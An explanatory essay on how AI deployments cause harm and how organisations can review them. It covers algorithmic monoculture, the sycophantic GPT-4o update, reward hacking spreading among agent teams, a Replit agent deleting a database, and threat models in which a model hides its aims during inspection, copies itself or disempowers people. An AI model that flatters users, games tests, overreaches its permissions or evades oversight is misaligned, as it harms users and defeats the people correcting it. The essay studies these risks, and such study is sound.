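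Records of real conversations would be better evidence. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess serious risks to people's physical and mental well-being and to give approved researchers access to data. Kempermann and colleagues argue that if those rules came to cover ChatGPT, approved researchers could use its records to run large-scale studies like theirs.

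The second experiment also relied on what people said they would tell a chatbot, and real users may leave out more. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a 2026 study in which chatbots identified medical problems 95% of the time in laboratory tests, but less than 35% of the time when volunteers asked the questions. Science News attributes the difference to how the volunteers wrote their questions. If people seeking advice about weight or debt write theirs in the same way, the answers they get will suit them less well than those in Kempermann and colleagues' second experiment.

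## Which harms show only across many users or over time?

Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject this applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screening tool and give it the same information, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both situations, so none of them could tell from its own records which situation it was in.

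### Errors that institutions share

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures its effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Independent failures would give a ratio of 1, while the ten employers with one tool have a ratio of almost two million. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects.

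Commercial products fall between the two extremes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared speech recognition systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which misheard 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of one set of recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings. They failed together on 12.9%, about 4.9 times as many. Improving one product did not help much with shared failures. Across all the types of system in the study, when one system improved, only 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones both its competitors had got wrong.

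Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In a simulation where 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. But the employers all had the same job description, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

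Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate agreement about qualifications from shared bias. They compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The share of applicants who were excluded, meaning that at least nine of the ten models tended to reject them, rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about who was qualified. But the post-trained models also tended to share a bias against older applicants, excluding 20.1% of them compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

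In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed real application records from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The records covered about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than expected by chance. In a simulation using the company's real models, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models had decided independently.

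For comparison, the same paper examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers made the invented applicants about equally attractive to employers. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would get more rejections than chance predicts even if every employer used an unrelated tool.

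Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared tool does not reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, because the runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it does not cover services that don't need to be rationed. If three hospitals use the same faulty software to read scans, a patient who seeks a second and third opinion gets the same wrong answer each time, and no other patient benefits.

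Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already proved that this loss can make employers worse off. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. If they share a ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice. If the second firm has its own ranking, it usually gets its own first choice, which is better on average under the paper's assumptions. A shared algorithm can therefore be accurate enough that each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost second judgement. Both firms would then hire better people if neither adopted it. The loss may be modest, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related model that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to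 overall welfare.

A standard formula gives the number of independent judgements that N correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, so asking the same model again adds little.

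An employer could review its own deployment thoroughly and still miss shared errors, because they appear only when someone tracks applicants across employers. The vendor may have the records to do this. Bone and colleagues want regulators to do it, using standard audits that compare the biases of different firms.

### When outputs shape the next inputs

Predictive policing software uses crime records to suggest where police should patrol. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but the software starts with 11 recorded crimes for North and 10 for South.

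1. The software sends the only patrol to North, which has more records.
2. The patrol finds one crime there and records it. Nobody is looking in South.
3. North now has 12 records and South still has 10, so the patrol returns to North.

After 100 days North has 111 records and South has 10. North's share of the records has risen from 52% to 92%, although crime is the same in both districts and every record is accurate. If residents of each district also report one crime a day, North's share rises only to 66%. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove in a mathematical model that residents' reports weaken this kind of feedback loop but do not remove it, and show that changing the data fed to the software can stop the loop. In this example, police could send some patrols to South and compare crimes found per patrol.

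Much of the evidence for this loop comes from models and simulations. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, without any police officer acting on its predictions. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

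In a Los Angeles field trial, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018) compared days when an algorithm chose patrol locations with days when crime analysts did. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Two of the three researchers had co-founded a predictive policing company. The trial is better evidence about arrests than a simulation, but it could not rule out a feedback loop, because the analysts also relied on past crime records and may have repeated the same bias.

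### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers create a similar loop when they train a model on users' ratings of its answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, which show whether people like an answer, not whether it is good for them. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it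 anyway because of the response from users in the trial.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy, promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when its metrics look good, and planned to let some volunteers try updates early.

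This was mainly a fault in the model, since fixing it fully meant replacing the model. A reviewer reading replies one at a time could have recognised the worst ones. But a single supportive reply is often appropriate, and the problem was how often the model gave one. OpenAI does not estimate how many people the update harmed.

### Long conversations

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That August, it added that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

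The clearest individual case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the chatbot kept reassuring him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analyzed 200 of the chatbot's messages using classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. More than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement". One such message could pass as encouragement, but over hundreds of them Brooks's belief went unchallenged in the conversation. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* responds to an earlier Times article about other users whom chatbots had sent "spiraling".

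Cases like these can't show how common the harm is. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as the chatbot confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted. Severe examples occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the rate of potentially harmful exchanges rose over time. Users also rated potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, which helps to explain why a trial based on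 ratings could miss a problem like the one in GPT-4o. The study measured the potential for harm and did not follow users to see what happened to them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams can also influence each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told the agents to report such problems and forbade them to write code just to pass the test. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

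Agents in teams could see their teammates' code, usually with a label that said whether an automatic check had accepted it. In one experiment, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record helps.

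The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached more agents when the links were random (34%) than when neighbours mostly shared the same neighbours (26%), but the experiment was too small to be confident about that difference. Early warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But in a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

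These cases are mixed because a competent reviewer would have rejected each faulty output, but the arrangement determined how common such outputs became. The model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Cheating can also start without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that picked up fraudulent proofs from a shared library, to which the platform automatically added every proof it accepted.

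### Medical models that get worse with age

A model can also become less reliable even if nobody changes it. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, measuring how well they ranked patients by risk (AUC) and whether their predictions were calibrated. If a calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them fall ill. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients.

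The figures are for the tests before launch, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk from medical scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

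In the first two systems, calibration worsened within months while the AUC barely changed. Nobody could have detected this by inspecting single predictions, because one patient's outcome can't show whether a 20% risk estimate was right. The decline matters when staff act on a fixed threshold, since too many or too few patients will cross it.

Missing and delayed data were more closely linked to the decline than changes in who the patients were. This helps monitoring because a hospital can see immediately when blood results are late, but may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. However, the study found associations in only four systems and did not measure whether any patient came to harm.

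### What monitoring in aggregate can detect

Developers can look for patterns across users without reading every conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see only groups that include enough different users to protect privacy.

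Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules, even though no single conversation necessarily did.

Clio's minimum group size also means it can miss a harm that affects only a few people. Its data end when the conversation does, so they do not show whether someone followed bad advice or recovered from a delusion. One company's logs also cannot show that a person got the same wrong answer from a competitor.

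Averages can also hide disparities that are present in the data. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators may suspect discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

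## Does the argument hold for catastrophic risks?

In most of the cases so far, someone could notice the mistake and change the system afterwards. That might not be possible after a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of people's control over their future. Whether output checks could prevent one depends on how it comes about. A single answer might give someone decisive help towards a weapon, or a model might pursue aims of its own. Many uses of AI might also do lasting damage to a society in combination, even if none were disastrous alone.

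### When one answer is enough

If a model helps an attacker past the hardest step in making a biological weapon, the attacker can copy the answer and leave, and the developer has no control over what happens next. A competent reviewer would have rejected the answer, so this is not a clear case of deployment harm. Output checks are the right tool here, together with limits on the model's capabilities.

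McDermid and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that leading developers had begun to publish by 2024. Google DeepMind's framework set capability thresholds beyond which a model would need stronger safeguards. At one level, the developer would have to argue, with evidence, that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues object that for harms this severe, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest counting every triggered safeguard as an incident, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was hurt.

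This works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose a model's safety training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, one request in a million gets past all three, so 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer. But if one request in 1,000 gets past all three for the same reason, which safety engineers call a common cause failure, the same 10,000 attempts produce about ten dangerous answers.

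Output checks can also miss catastrophic risks, because harmless-looking pieces of information can add up to something dangerous. Filters usually run outside the model, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. The most robust safety argument is therefore the one McDermid and colleagues call inability, which is that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve.

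### When a model pursues aims of its own

Training might give a model an aim that its developers did not intend, and the model might then acquire money, computing power or influence to pursue it. This danger comes from the model, because a model without that aim could be safe in the same deployment. Good behaviour under inspection is weak evidence that a model has no such aim.

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop them evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. They evolved this without being able to plan or deceive,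 because the test eliminated every fast replicator except those that happened to pass it.

A capable model might get the same result by reasoning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that if developers give more influence to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. He does not claim to know how often training would produce systems that seek influence this way.

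Korzekwa's other objection is that product safety rules usually assume the public is at risk only after a product's release. A review at launch would be too late to prevent the harm a highly capable model could do while its developer was still testing it, for example by manipulating staff or copying itself to other computers.

But the developer's own use of a model is also a deployment, even if no customer has access. The model's permissions, and whether anyone is watching its work and can stop it, determine how much harm it could do if it had a bad aim. As with other irreversible actions, withholding a permission is safer than relying on someone to notice its misuse. However, a developer that keeps its best model away from its own code and experiments gives up much of the model's value.

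Careful deployment does not remove the danger entirely. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees that people would understand AI systems better if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each deployment, but adds that some risk would remain even without almost all of the aggravating factors in the talk. Delegation also becomes harder to undo. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagines people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

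### When no single act is catastrophic

Output checks are least effective when every output is acceptable and the damage comes from interactions among many people and systems. Four arguments describe how this could happen.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that sorting risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm. Railways, on one account, made the First World War more likely because their interlocking timetables meant governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second state might strike first for fear of losing its weapons, and the resulting war might not involve any AI.

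A deployment-level review would probably miss this too, because the danger lies in how a rival reacts to the tracking software. Reviewers could find the software itself accurate, secure and well supervised. Reducing the danger takes agreements between states.

The main difficulty with structural explanations is testing them, since almost any disaster has structural causes in hindsight. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate the role of the railways, and they leave open how plausible the nuclear scenario is. In their Uber crash example, they attribute the disabled emergency brake to engineers' fear that their car would look worse than competitors' cars. The NTSB later gave a technical reason, reporting that Volvo's braking was switched off because the two systems conflicted. Both explanations may be partly right, but the radar conflict is much easier to verify than the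 engineers' motive.

Christiano's essay describes a slower decline, in which AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure than goals they can't. Police might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and investors might grow richer on paper while losing control over their money. At first, people would notice and choose better measures, much as OpenAI did after the sycophantic update. Eventually the corrections would become too complex for people to make, and the systems that took over this work would also be optimized for something measurable. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

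*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay about a similar scenario, argues that this state is unlikely to last because it requires AI that stays somewhat misaligned, but not so misaligned that it seeks power. Developers would meanwhile have millions of highly capable AI systems working on alignment, which would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work. This objection is strong if people can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good, but if they can't, Christiano's problem applies to the research as well.

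*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a modest shock makes it collapse. In the paper's 2040 scenario, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

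Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also resist, and conflict can slow or reverse a trend. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, but the scenario doesn't explain why these would keep falling short. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, because it suggests that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause severe social conflict.

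*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Companies need workers, who also spend their wages as customers. If AI did most of this work, elections and markets could continue while people's influence over them shrank. Some states funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and respond to them less.

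Fixing one institution can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. The payments replace lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this shift in dependence can happen even if each AI system meets its own specification, so checking the systems one by one would not reveal it. They propose measuring it directly, for example by tracking the share of companies' major decisions that AI systems make.

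The best reply, also from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that some people would keep their power. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the income would go to the owners of capital, and political leaders could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. The essay's guess is that, if alignment were solved, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This weakens the claim about humanity as a whole. But most people would still lose their influence if a small elite kept all the power, and output checks would not prevent that because each system would be obeying its owner.

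### Human approval in military targeting

People can lose influence without losing formal authority, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Military targeting is a current setting where this could happen. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources, highlights possible targets and suggests which weapons to use. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS also quotes an assessment of earlier exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000.

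Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, while AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, DefenseScoop reported. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though people could spend longer on each target because many work at once and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war. But the more targets there are, the more checking the approvers need to do. If it takes two hours to compare a target's file with recent images and other databases, 1,000 targets take 2,000 hours, or a day's work for 250 people on eight-hour shifts. Software that finds targets faster adds to this work unless it also speeds up the checking.

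On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab reportedly killed more than 120 children, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, the site had once counted as a military facility, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

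Someone who approved the strike from the main database could have read the file correctly and still made a terrible mistake. The deployment had no link between two databases, and no one had clearly decided whose job it was to look for outdated records. These accounts rely on unnamed officials and don't make clear how much the software contributed compared with the old records. The Yeshiva World reports that the command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could help, but only if the AI has access to records like the one from 2019.

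CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, although those tools were much older. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Competition makes it harder to slow down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

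### What everyday cases can show about rare disasters

Some safety scientists think that talk of catastrophe distracts from deployments that are already hurting people. They can point to documented injuries and to remedies that worked, while the catastrophes remain hypothetical. They also doubt that anyone can judge a capability without knowing how it will be used. McDermid and colleagues, who want the two fields to learn from each other, note that a model's ability to act autonomously could be dangerous or could help search for signs of cancer. Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative view can bring the two sides together, because it treats everyday harms as a possible route to catastrophe.

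Korzekwa is among the researchers who think experience with ordinary products is a poor guide to highly capable AI. Unlike a faulty brake, such an AI might behave better during an inspection, and it might be dangerous before it is deployed. Korzekwa still accepts that rules modelled on product safety could be a useful part of a wider policy.

A good safety record says little about very rare events. If n independent deployments run for a year without a catastrophe, the highest annual rate p that is still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, comes from:

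(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a thousand deployments run without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Even after a million, it could be as high as about 3 in a million, which would mean about three catastrophes a year among a million deployments. Both estimates assume that next year's models will behave like this year's.

Everyday cases show more about people and organisations than about models that try to avoid detection. The principal at Kenwood missed a cancellation, and OpenAI launched an update although some of its testers had doubts. The same weaknesses could matter if the alert were about a model copying itself to another computer. A company might assign better staff to such alerts, but those staff would have less practice because real alerts would be rare. Sepsis software does not try to avoid detection, so its record can't show how well monitoring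 would work against a model that did.

Organisations also learn from everyday failures because they survive them. Uber brought back the second operator after a death, but nobody could make such a correction after an unrecoverable catastrophe. Christiano worries that if developers promptly fix small failures, they may get no warning from medium-sized ones before something worse happens. When developers fix a small failure, they could also ask what damage the system would have done with wider permissions. Lemkin was able to restore the database that the Replit agent deleted, but the loss would have been permanent if the agent had also been able to delete the earlier versions.

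## What does a deployment-level review involve, and does it find the hazards?

A full review of a deployment has roughly seven steps, although organisations often skip some or take them in a different order:

1. State what the system is for and which people the organisation will use it on.
2. Map who receives each output and what they can do with it.
3. Analyse the hazards and write requirements that would prevent them.
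4. Test the system on the organisation's own cases, preferably before anyone acts on the results.
5. Release it in stages.
6. Monitor what happens to people, and whether the assumptions behind the review still hold.
7. Decide in advance what would make the organisation stop, and who can give the order.

The charity behind the Tessa chatbot could have found the problem at the first step, since it was about to give a prevention tool to people who were already ill. The later steps get less attention. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of frameworks for introducing AI into healthcare, in which 84% of the frameworks covered planning, 60% covered evaluation and only 24% covered improvement after launch.

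### Working through the school gun alerts

Nancy Leveson's method for the third step is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Leveson (2026) treats safety as a problem of control in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. People act on their beliefs about a situation, and software acts on the information it holds. Feedback keeps both up to date, and an accident can follow if that feedback is wrong, late or missing. The gun-detection system at Kenwood High School can illustrate STPA's four steps.

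The first step is to list losses and hazards. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018, defines a loss as any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the school, two losses are obvious:

- L1: A gunman kills or injures someone.
- L2: Police injure, traumatise or wrongly detain someone.

The hazards are the states of the whole system that could lead to these losses:

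- H1: Someone has a gun at school, and nobody who could respond knows. (L1)
- H2: Armed police confront someone because of an alert that no reviewer has confirmed. (L2)

"The software mistakes a snack for a gun" does not belong on this list because it describes a fault in one component. The handbook treats such a fault as a possible cause of a hazard, and warns that analysts who start with component faults tend to overlook other causes. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. For H2, the constraint is that armed police must not confront anyone over an unconfirmed alert.

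The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can do what and how they know when to do it. Under Baltimore County Public Schools' official procedure, only the safety office calls the police. But the other staff who receive alerts could also phone the police, so the diagram needs to include that route too.

| Who | What they can do | How they know an alert's status |
|---|---|---|
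| Safety office | Confirm or cancel the alert, call the police | They examine the image |
| Principal | Call the school's police officer | One text for the alert, another for a cancellation |
| School's police officer | Call the local precinct | From the principal |
| Precinct | Send armed officers | From whoever calls |

In the third step, analysts examine each action for ways it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four, applied here to a request for armed police:

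| How the action can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | A student has a gun, but everyone assumes someone else has called | H1 |
| Someone takes it | The principal reports an alert that the safety office has cancelled | H2 |
| The timing or order is wrong | The principal calls before the safety office has decided | H2 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Officers keep looking for a gunman after learning of the cancellation | H2 |

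The fourth step is to ask why each of these might happen. The principal would report a cancelled alert if they believed it was still active, so the analyst looks at how the principal would learn otherwise. The only source is a second text message, which could arrive late or go unread while the principal watches the video. That is what happened at Kenwood. The analysis leads to requirements such as these:

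- Nobody who can summon police should be able to view an alert without also seeing whether a reviewer has cancelled it.
- The precinct must check an alert's status with the safety office before sending armed officers.
- If the safety office has not decided within a set time, everyone must treat the alert as real.

The last requirement protects against H1 but makes H2 more likely. STPA makes this conflict visible, though it does not determine how long the set time should be.

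This example benefits from hindsight. Anyone who knows the story will put the principal in the diagram and pay attention to the second text. An analyst working in 2023 would probably have found the problem too, because the method requires asking what happens if each message doesn't arrive. But it would have been one of at least 48 scenarios (four parties, four kinds of unsafe action and three possible causes for each), and the school system might not have treated it as urgent.

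### How STPA compares with older methods

A test is fairer when the analysts don't already know the system's flaws. Leveson describes one such test, involving a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experts examined it using HAZOP, a standard chemical industry method for working out what happens if conditions such as flow or pressure depart from the design. They recommended 436 actions but missed that a valve needed to close when another part of the plant shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same design without knowing about the fire, and identified the cause with less than half the people and in less than half the time.

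This is good evidence that STPA can find hazards that a careful older analysis misses, but it comes from one plant and one accident. Leveson invented the method, and Thomas was among the researchers who made the comparison. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

An independent experiment is smaller but better controlled. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. The methods were STPA, fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part could fail.

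| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the safety requirements the groups wrote down | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA took the longest but still produced the most requirements per minute. However, the students were beginners, and the experiment didn't test whether the requirements would prevent accidents. No method covered every type of requirement, which is a reason to use more than one on a dangerous system.

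Researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that STPA can reveal risky scenarios that are not obvious. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This goal is sensible but much harder to check than whether a principal can see a cancellation, because developers can't reliably measure everything a model can do. These papers show that analysts can apply STPA to advanced AI, but without a record of similar accidents to compare the results against, they don't show that it finds the hazards that matter.

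### Silent trials

In a silent trial, an organisation runs the system on live cases but hides the outputs from the people making decisions. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes one for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier tests to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the image format, and the proportion of blockages on the left and right sides had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial, doctors would have received useless predictions.

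El Arab and colleagues cite a review of 75 silent evaluations, which found that performance was often lower than in tests on old records. But many of these evaluations measured only technical performance, with little attention to how staff would use the system.

A silent trial also cannot show how people react to outputs, because nobody sees them. A trial at Kenwood would have revealed within weeks that most alerts were false, but not that a principal might miss a cancellation. Rare events require large or long trials. If 2% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a trial needs about 5,000 patients to include 100 cases. A school could run a silent trial for decades without a real gun appearing, so it would learn almost nothing about how often the software misses guns. Staged tests with replica guns and drills involving staff could fill some of these gaps.

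### Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

A staged release limits how many people a hidden problem can reach. An organisation can start with one clinic or school, or give the system fewer permissions at first. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends letting AI agents take low-risk actions automatically, but requiring a person's confirmation for medium-risk actions and an independent check for high-risk ones. An agent could then gain permissions as evidence accumulates.

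Each stage has to be large enough to reveal the problem. If a system seriously harms one person in 1,000, a first stage of 100 people has a 90% chance of passing without serious harm. When harm does occur, someone must still recognise that the system caused it.

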